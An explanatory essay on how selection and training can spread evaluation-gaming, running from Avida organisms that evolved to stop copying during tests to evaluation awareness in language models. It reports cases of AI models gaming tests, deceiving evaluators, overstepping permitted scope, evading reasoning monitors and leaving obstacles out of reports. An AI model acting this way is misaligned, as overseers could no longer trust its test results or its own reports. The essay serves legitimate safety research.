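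Ofria wanted to know how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. At high rates, a population that copies itself slowly can outcompete a faster one if mutations harm it less. To study this robustness separately, he added a check to stop the organisms from simply evolving to copy themselves faster.

1. Pause the system whenever a mutation occurs.
2. Run the mutant in an isolated test environment and measure how fast it copies itself.
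3. Delete the mutant if it is faster than its parent. Otherwise leave it in the population.

Copying rates should then have stayed level. They did at first, but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

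The gate removed only mutants that copied themselves too fast, so one that made no copies during the test could pass. Rejecting those mutants as well would have done no harm, because an organism that really can't copy itself leaves no descendants anyway. But that would probably have stopped only this version of the trick, since a mutant that slowed down during the test instead of stopping would still have passed.

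Ofria's first fix was to give the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survived, it copied itself faster afterwards. Repeating the test would have caught more of these organisms, but not all. Over ten tests, an organism that performs the task half the time has a 0.1% chance of never performing it, while one that performs it a tenth of the time has a 35% chance.

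Ofria's second fix worked. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The organisms could no longer gain by behaving differently in a separate test.

Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts from researchers and chose the most striking of 90 submissions. They don't say how quickly the trait spread in Ofria's experiment or how many runs produced it. The experiment shows that selection can produce test-dependent behaviour in very simple programs, but not how often this happens.

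### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, explains how a trait can spread although nobody selects for it. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the amount of some trait that a candidate has, and w is the number of copies it leaves in the next round. A bar marks an average over all candidates, so Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from one round to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The last term is the average change in the trait between a parent and its copies, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves. It includes all changes from causes other than selection, such as mutation or further training.

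The selector's criterion affects the equation only through w, so a trait spreads if the candidates that have it survive more often, for whatever reason. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that a covariance does not establish a cause, and that a third factor may affect both the trait and survival. For example, a more capable language model may solve more problems and also be better at recognising tests. Selecting for solved problems would then make test recognition more common, even if recognising a test never changed a score.

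Selection doesn't spread a trick that helps every candidate equally. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores them by comparing their output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted those files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score. The trick ruined the test but gave that candidate no advantage, so the covariance between using the trick and scoring well was about zero.

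### Ten rounds with a recognisable test

Suppose 10 of 100 candidates recognise tests and always pass them. The other 90 behave the same in and out of tests and pass 60% of the time. The selector removes the candidates that fail and copies the survivors until there are 100 again. On average, 10 recognisers and 54 others survive the first round, so recognisers are 10 of the 64 survivors, or 15.6%.

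The Price equation gives the same answer. Let z be 1 for a candidate that recognises the test and 0 for any other, and let w, the candidate's fitness, be its chance of survival, since all survivors are then copied equally.

average survival = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64

covariance = 0.1 × 1 − 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.036

Copies inherit the trait unchanged, so the last term is zero. The recognisers' share therefore rises by 0.036 / 0.64, or 5.6 percentage points. Each further round multiplies the ratio of recognisers to other candidates by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

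| Rounds of selection | Share of recognisers | Average pass rate on the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 64% |
| 1 | 16% | 66% |
| 3 | 34% | 74% |
| 5 | 59% | 84% |
| 10 | 95% | 98% |

The pass rate climbs from 64% to 98% even though no candidate has improved. If the candidates that recognise the test behave like the others outside it, the rate of acceptable behaviour outside tests stays at 60% throughout.

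Recognisers spread faster when fewer of the other candidates can pass the test honestly, so a strict test selects more strongly for recognising it than an easy one does. Recognisers would make up 24% of the pool after ten rounds if the other candidates passed 90% of the time, but 36% after a single round if the others passed 20% of the time.

### Assumptions behind the example

The Price equation describes one round of selection, and Frank notes that it can't predict the results of many rounds on its own. The figures for later rounds depend on further assumptions, and changing those assumptions can slow or stop the spread.

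The trait spreads only if copies inherit it. If half of the recognisers' copies lost the ability, the share after one round would be 7.8% instead of 15.6%, lower than at the start, and it would keep falling. Copying a network's weights preserves the ability, but a new network that inherits only hyperparameters may have to learn it from scratch.

Selection also can't spread a trait that no candidate has. In Avida, mutations supplied the trait. If only one candidate in a million were a recogniser, recognisers would take about 27 rounds to reach half of the pool. That is a short time for digital evolution, but at that frequency a developer choosing among ten checkpoints would almost certainly have no recogniser in the pool.

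The recognisers will miss some tests unless the tests resemble one another. If they recognised only half of the tests and passed the rest at the normal 60% rate, their share after ten rounds would be 66% instead of 95%. Switching to a completely unfamiliar test would stop their share from growing but would not reduce it, because they would pass at the same rate as everyone else.

The example assumes that the other candidates pass by luck. Suppose instead that 54 of the 90 always pass because they behave well, and the other 36 always fail. The first round removes all 36. After that every candidate passes, and the recognisers stay at 15.6%. When good behaviour is also heritable and the test measures it reliably, recognisers have no advantage over the well-behaved candidates. A noisy test gives them one, because it sometimes fails a well-behaved candidate but never a recogniser.

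Frank argues that the Price equation is useful because it separates selection from everything else that contributes to the total change. Some critics dismiss the equation as a tautology, and he agrees that it is only an exact way of rewriting that total. An AI developer can use it to identify what to measure, which is the covariance between a trait and survival, but can't tell from the equation in advance whether that covariance is positive.

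*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) extends this kind of mathematics to AI systems that design their successors. People decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. Harris supposes that this amount is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the system. He proves that both parts approach their highest reachable values if three conditions hold: the total has an upper limit, each part changes independently of the other, and every system has at least a small fixed chance of producing a copy that only ever copies itself. Without assumptions like these, selection may not even raise average fitness.

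This result comes from a model rather than an experiment, and it would change if deception made a system less capable. Harris suggests that automated, objective criteria could remove the selection pressure to deceive human evaluators, though systems might still exploit flaws in the criteria. That happened in Ofria's experiment, where the organisms evolved to behave differently during the test even though it was automatic and used an objective measurement.

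### The behavioral selection model

*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies similar reasoning to the motives inside a single AI system. It builds on the behavioral selection model, which describes a system as a collection of cognitive patterns, such as goals and habits, that drive its behaviour. According to this model, the patterns most likely to influence a deployed system are those whose actions during training did most to get them selected. Selection here includes both reinforcement learning, which strengthens some patterns within one network, and a developer's choice among finished models.

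Three kinds of motive would do well under this process.

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something closely tied to it. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which wants a high reward in training.
- Schemers want something that selection would let them achieve later, such as long-term power. They perform well in training as a means to that end.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives that together score well, such as writing code that passes only the given test cases and telling users what they like to hear.

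A kludge of drives, reward-seeking and scheming can all lead to nearly the same behaviour in training, so they get nearly the same scores. If the scores are equal, the covariance between motive and selection in the Price equation is zero. Suppose training gives 60% of candidates a kludge of drives and makes 30% reward-seekers and 10% schemers, and all of them pass 95% of tests. After ten rounds of selection, the expected proportions are still 60, 30 and 10. The result depends on how likely training was to produce each motive, which Redwood Research calls the "implicit priors".

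Arguments about these priors point in several directions. A single goal that applies everywhere may be easier to learn than a patchwork of drives, because training reinforces it in more situations. This favours reward-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, that it should seek reward only because this serves a later goal. A model doesn't need that step to earn reward in training, so the step may fade and leave a reward-seeker.

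*Scheming AIs* (2023) weighs this disadvantage against a counting argument, which is that many different long-term goals would give a system a reason to scheme. It assigns a subjective probability of roughly 25% to scheming, assuming that the system pursues goals and understands its situation.

One general goal may also not be simpler. It saves effort only if a system can work out many useful behaviours from it. If the goal only makes the system try to do well on tests, training could produce that habit directly, without the goal.

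The difference between motives matters after deployment, when a schemer might try to disable oversight while a kludge keeps its usual habits. Redwood Research discusses an "honest test" for distinguishing them, in which developers truthfully offer a system control over its own training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should give itself the maximum reward, even though this reveals its motive, whereas a schemer should decline so that it still gets deployed. But a system may not believe the offer, especially if earlier training punished systems that accepted one.

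Critics responded that the behavioral selection model leaves out important causes. Habryka, for example, pointed out that it ignores how an AI system might change its motives by reflecting on them. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, accepts this and says reflection might even be the dominant cause. It also concedes that the model omits the specific ways a motive can arise in training. The post predicts that motives will keep changing after deployment too, as systems gain better memory and exchange more information, much as culture shapes human motives in ways natural selection doesn't explain.

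These concessions seriously weaken predictions about what a future system will want. They weaken less the narrower point that motives that produce the same behaviour get the same score. Current models may not have a clear motive. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes their misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, though increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

### Language models that recognise evaluations

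Some language models have the trait in the worked example, at least to some degree. Researchers call it evaluation awareness, and the simplest way to measure it is to have a judge read a model's written reasoning and look for remarks about being tested.

The rates depend heavily on what counts as such a remark. The judge's instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count hedged suspicions and comments about being in a simulated environment, but give higher scores to confident statements. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) also separates passing suspicion from explicit statements, but excludes remarks about a reviewer who is part of the scenario. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes the same problem in AI developers' published reports. A shared benchmark such as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) could make comparisons easier.

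A low rate of remarks about being tested is also not reassuring. *Training Natural Schemers* compared a model that behaves differently depending on oversight with an untrained base model and a control. The base model and the control mentioned being in a test in 6–23% of episodes, and the oversight-dependent model in only 0–1%. It may have been responding to the reviewer in the scenario without considering whether the whole scenario was a test. A selector that looked for remarks about tests would have rated the oversight-dependent model the safest of the three.

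*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tasks. It treats their frequency as a lower bound on how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without saying so.

Researchers can look for unspoken awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. In all six models, the probe at the best layer could rank a pair of prompts, one of each kind, correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' activations contain information about the difference, but not that the models use it. The probe could also be responding to some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their style.

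To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it was in a test, then placed it in scenarios that offered a tempting chance to misbehave. In some cases, the steered model was more likely to take a misaligned action. This is the best evidence here that recognising a test can make a language model look safer than it is, but it covers one model and only some scenarios, and steering may have had side effects unrelated to awareness.

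### Was it selection or training?

A trait can become more common from one model to the next because developers kept the models that had it, or because further training strengthened it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides evidence of the second. It followed checkpoints in OpenAI's o3 line and found that reasoning about how a grader would score an answer became more common during reinforcement learning. These checkpoints belong to one lineage, so the increase doesn't show that anyone favoured grader-aware models. The checkpoints rarely recognised a prompt as a test of their preferences and then chose against the grader's stated preference. The later GPT-5.5 did this markedly more often, but only when the grader's preference appeared in the user's message.

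The other results above come from measuring particular models, not from comparing the candidates a developer kept with those it rejected. They show that the trait exists and sometimes affects behaviour, two of the conditions for selection to spread it, but they don't show that selection has spread it.

A developer could use the Price equation to separate the effect of selection from that of training. Suppose 20 checkpoints mention being in a test in 10% of episodes on average, and the five that the developer selects do so in 14%. After another round of training, the descendants of those five do so in 25%. Selection then accounts for 4 points of the 15-point rise and training for the other 11. Comparing only the first generation with the last would show the total rise but not how much came from each. The developer would need to save the rejected checkpoints, which a pipeline might otherwise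 delete, and repeat the measurement over several rounds, since a 4-point difference based on five checkpoints could easily be chance.

A model's remarks about being tested are a poor measure here, because it can stop making them without behaving any differently. A better measure is the gap between its behaviour in familiar tests and in situations it is less likely to recognise as tests. The Foretellix CTO Blog, written by an engineer who has worked on verifying computer chips and self-driving cars, recommends testing earlier snapshots of a system on fresh scenarios to find when such a gap first appeared. If the gap grows steadily along a single line of checkpoints, training is the likely cause. If some candidates already had it when they entered the pool and survived more often than the rest, the selector contributed.

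## Alignment tests as the selector

A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when developers rely on that test to decide whether the model is safe. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers intend, such as whether it stays within the permissions a user gave it and reports truthfully on its own work. When a model fails, the developers can discard it and train another, or keep training the same one until it passes. A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety if they keep training the same model.

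### Discarding failures or training them away

AI safety researchers have used a small example to debate this choice since March 2025. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. 90% of aligned models pass an alignment test, and 90% of misaligned ones fail it.

Suppose the developer tries 1,000 ideas. They produce 100 aligned models, of which 90 pass, and 900 misaligned ones, of which 90 also pass. Half of the 180 passing models are aligned. A developer who tries ideas at random until one passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model, and needs about 5.6 attempts on average (1/0.18).

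Now suppose the developer adds a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test. The example assumes that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would produce a misaligned model that passes. Gradient descent will probably make that small change before it makes the model aligned. If every model ends up passing, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to 10%.

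A person who wants to give money to a French speaker faces a similar choice. If she stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase, the first to succeed will probably speak French. If she puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, people who don't speak French will look up the translation.

The 50% is calculated from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about what gradient descent would do. The table shows what happens if training makes only some of the failing models pass the test, without changing whether they are aligned.

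| Failing models that learn to pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 35% | 3.8 |
| 25% | 24% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 16% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 10% | 1 |

If training hides the problem in only a quarter of the failures, the chance already drops by more than half. The developer would also need fewer attempts to get a pass, so the log would look encouraging.

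### A lower base rate, and a second test

Discarding failures works well only if aligned models are reasonably common and the test separates them from the rest. Bayes' rule gives the result for other numbers:

odds after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. The ratio of pass rates is 9, so the odds are even for a model that passes. The weaker test in the table below passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones.

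| Ideas that work | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 45% | 18% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 9.3 |
| 1% | 45% | 2% | 2.2 |

In the last row, discarding failures raises the chance from 1% to 2%, which is hardly worth the cost of the extra run.

No developer knows these numbers for a real model. A developer can estimate a test's pass rates by planting known faults, for instance by fine-tuning models to flatter users or hide mistakes to varying degrees, and counting how many the test catches. This count is more informative than the share of ordinary models that pass, although misalignment that arises by accident may look different from the planted kind. Planting faults also doesn't provide an estimate of how many training ideas work.

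Adding a second test can help a lot. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs about 11 attempts to get one. But if half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance is only 64%, and if all of them do, the second test adds nothing. A misaligned model that can tell when it is being tested, like the digital organisms in Avida, might pass any number of tests that way.

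### Learning from each failure

The calculation also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. In practice, one research community produces most of the ideas, and successive runs often differ in only a few settings. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and half the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do. The average idea still has a 10% chance of working, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned.

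But a developer who keeps testing models until one passes will eventually get a pass even if alignment is hard. The overall chance that the chosen model is aligned is only 18%. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the chance is about 6%. The five failures are strong evidence that alignment is hard, so anyone judging the sixth model needs to know about them.

Developers also use each failure to decide how to change the recipe before trying again. A change may fix the underlying problem or only the symptom that the test detects, and either raises the score. By repeating this process, developers optimise against the test even if they never include it in the loss. Suppose a recipe and all its small variants produce misaligned models, and each variant has an independent 10% chance of passing the test. After 20 variants, there is an 88% chance that at least one has passed.

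This is much slower than gradient descent. Machine-learning developers overfit their validation sets far less than their training data, and this is the best practical argument for keeping alignment tests out of training. The argument is weaker when the test is small and developers consult it hundreds of times, given the overfitting that Cawley and Talbot found. A final test that nobody sees during development, like the fresh questions in HeirCommit, would help here too.

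### When training on the measure is better

A published reply to the original argument accepts the Bayes calculation but rejects the rule that developers should never train on a measure of alignment. It argues that training on a test affects both factors in the formula, because the training may make a pass less informative but may also make more of the models aligned.

In the example, training that lets every model pass lowers the ratio of pass rates from 9 to just 1. To match the 50% from discarding failures, the training would have to make 40 of every 90 misaligned models aligned. That is unlikely if models can easily get round the test, but may be possible if the test measures something closely tied to good behaviour. Training would also take one attempt, compared with an average of 5.6 for discarding.

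The reply also disputes the step from "a small change would be enough" to "training will make that change", because the rest of the loss matters too. If it already gives a 10-unit advantage either to models that pass the test or to models that fail it, a 1-unit penalty for failing makes little difference. A small penalty is most likely to teach concealment when the rest of the loss is nearly the same for both.

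On this view, the best measures to train on are those a model can't yet fake. A weak model early in training may have no way to pass a test of honesty except by answering honestly. If the values it learns from this persist as it becomes more capable, the training will have helped, even though the same test is useless later. The reply's case for early training depends heavily on whether early values do persist, which is uncertain.

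Selecting for skills that good behaviour requires is safer. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Forgetting an instruction not to do something directly causes a model to do it, so a model is less likely to improve on this measure while still behaving badly. OpenAI also built tests from failures it had seen in real use, and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour after deployment. This is useful evidence for training on measures of alignment, because the improvement extended beyond the tests.

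Developers should keep a test out of training if a capable model could pass it by deceiving them, since training on such tests would destroy the best means of detecting deception. They can sometimes also remove from ordinary training the tasks that teach a model how to get around a test. More models would then fail the test, but passing it would be stronger evidence of alignment. Some measures are harmful to train on at all. For example, a penalty for confessing mistakes would fall mostly on honest models, because a dishonest model could avoid it by not confessing.

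Holding back a test requires more training runs. At $10 billion per run, the reply's illustrative price, 5.6 attempts would cost $56 billion. In the original example, a developer who can afford only three attempts has a 55% chance that all three models fail, and must then release a failed model or release nothing. On a budget that small, raising the chance that the first model is aligned may matter more than keeping the test informative.

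The reply recommends using good tests on cheap trial runs to identify bad training ideas and drop them before the expensive run. If one idea produces an aligned model 80% of the time and another never does, the first idea's models will pass the example's test 74% of the time and the second's 10%, so ten trial runs of each would usually be enough to tell them apart. This makes better use of the test than discarding models one by one. But an idea that reliably produces models good at hiding misalignment would also do well in the trials, and lessons from small models may not carry over to larger ones, as Mahadik and colleagues found with training settings.

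### What OpenAI trains on and what it holds back

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a developer using both approaches. During training, OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks. It then tested the finished model in situations not used in training and compared it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Relation to training | GPT-5.6 Sol failed | GPT-6 Astra failed |
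|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a refusal from the model that reviews its commands | Built after training ended | 5% | 0% |
| Respecting access warnings | Built after training ended | 64% | 19% |
| Leaving a decoy target alone during very hard hacking tasks | No decoy tasks built to train for it | 55.4% | 0% |

These results are better evidence than the same scores on training tasks would be. They suggest that the general penalty for cheating carried over to some new situations. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on the decoy test doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary.

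An outside test supports that caution. The UK AI Security Institute simulated hard hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions outside the task, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it could behave better in real situations. Still, a developer relying only on the decoy test would have seen no failures on a fairly similar temptation.

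Keeping a test out of training also doesn't help much if the model recognises it. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the results can be treated like those of a test it saw during training. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, partly for this reason and partly because it had only three days.

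OpenAI partly addressed this concern by replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models and using a monitor to flag seriously misaligned actions. The monitor flagged 34 actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. Among tasks where neither model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test, the reduction was about 57%. The improvement therefore does not depend on tasks where the reasoning showed such awareness, though a model may be aware of a test without writing it.

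OpenAI tries to preserve GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning as a measure of alignment, and is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on that reasoning during training. Even so, the model included less incriminating information in its reasoning than earlier models and was better at controlling what it wrote there, an ability that grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, but the result suggests that a measure can become less informative even when developers avoid training on it.

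### GPT-6.1 Astra: the tests it failed

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model had been due in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it fell short in two areas:

- Deception. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done.
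- Scope authorisation. It pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model was less lazy than earlier models, meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. She described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. A selector that counted only completed tasks would tend to favour a model that oversteps its permissions. If it counted only violations, it would favour one that gives up early. OpenAI treated scope and honesty as minimum standards, so better task performance could not make up for failing to meet them.

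The public accounts describe the failures without giving rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model was from passing. CNA reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release, whereas *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that OpenAI planned to find out what caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

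More broadly, according to that post, OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Testing early fits the reply's advice, since a weaker model has fewer ways to fake a result and abandoning it wastes less compute. But each extra test also gives the developers another result to respond to, so they would have to hold some tests back for a fair check at the end.

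### GPT-6.2 Astra: later scores and unknown parentage

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The AI commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings of its system card, which compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra:

- It performed about as well on most alignment tests, particularly those in which it worked as an agent.
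- It was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.
- It showed more signs of recognising evaluations.
- In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

These comparisons don't show whether the new model is better than GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed. The new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at mentioning obstacles, so OpenAI did not require improvement on every alignment measure for release. Incomplete reporting was also one reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but without rates for both that model and the new one, nobody outside OpenAI can say which model's reporting was worse.

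thezvi thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve. The increase in test recognition gives that view some support, since the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if a model recognises more of its tests. How much weaker depends on whether recognition changes what the model does.

OpenAI responded to at least one bad test result by repairing the candidate models instead of discarding them. It found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. By thezvi's account, this solved only part of the problem. Tests with newly invented jailbreaks would be the best check on the repair.

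It is unknown whether OpenAI also repaired GPT-6.1 Astra, and there appears to be no public information about which weights OpenAI started from when it trained GPT-6.2 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) calls the new model the successor to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the two on performance and price, but a model's place in a product series doesn't show which weights it was trained from. OpenAI could have continued training GPT-6.1 Astra, gone back to an earlier checkpoint or started a new run. The order of the releases fits all three possibilities and doesn't show that the failed tests led to any particular change in the later model.

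The new model's passes on the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed would be weak evidence of alignment if OpenAI had continued from Astra and trained it on those tests, and stronger evidence if OpenAI had begun from another starting point and kept the tests out of training. To apply the Bayes calculation, an outsider would also need to know how many other candidates OpenAI tested and rejected before choosing this one.
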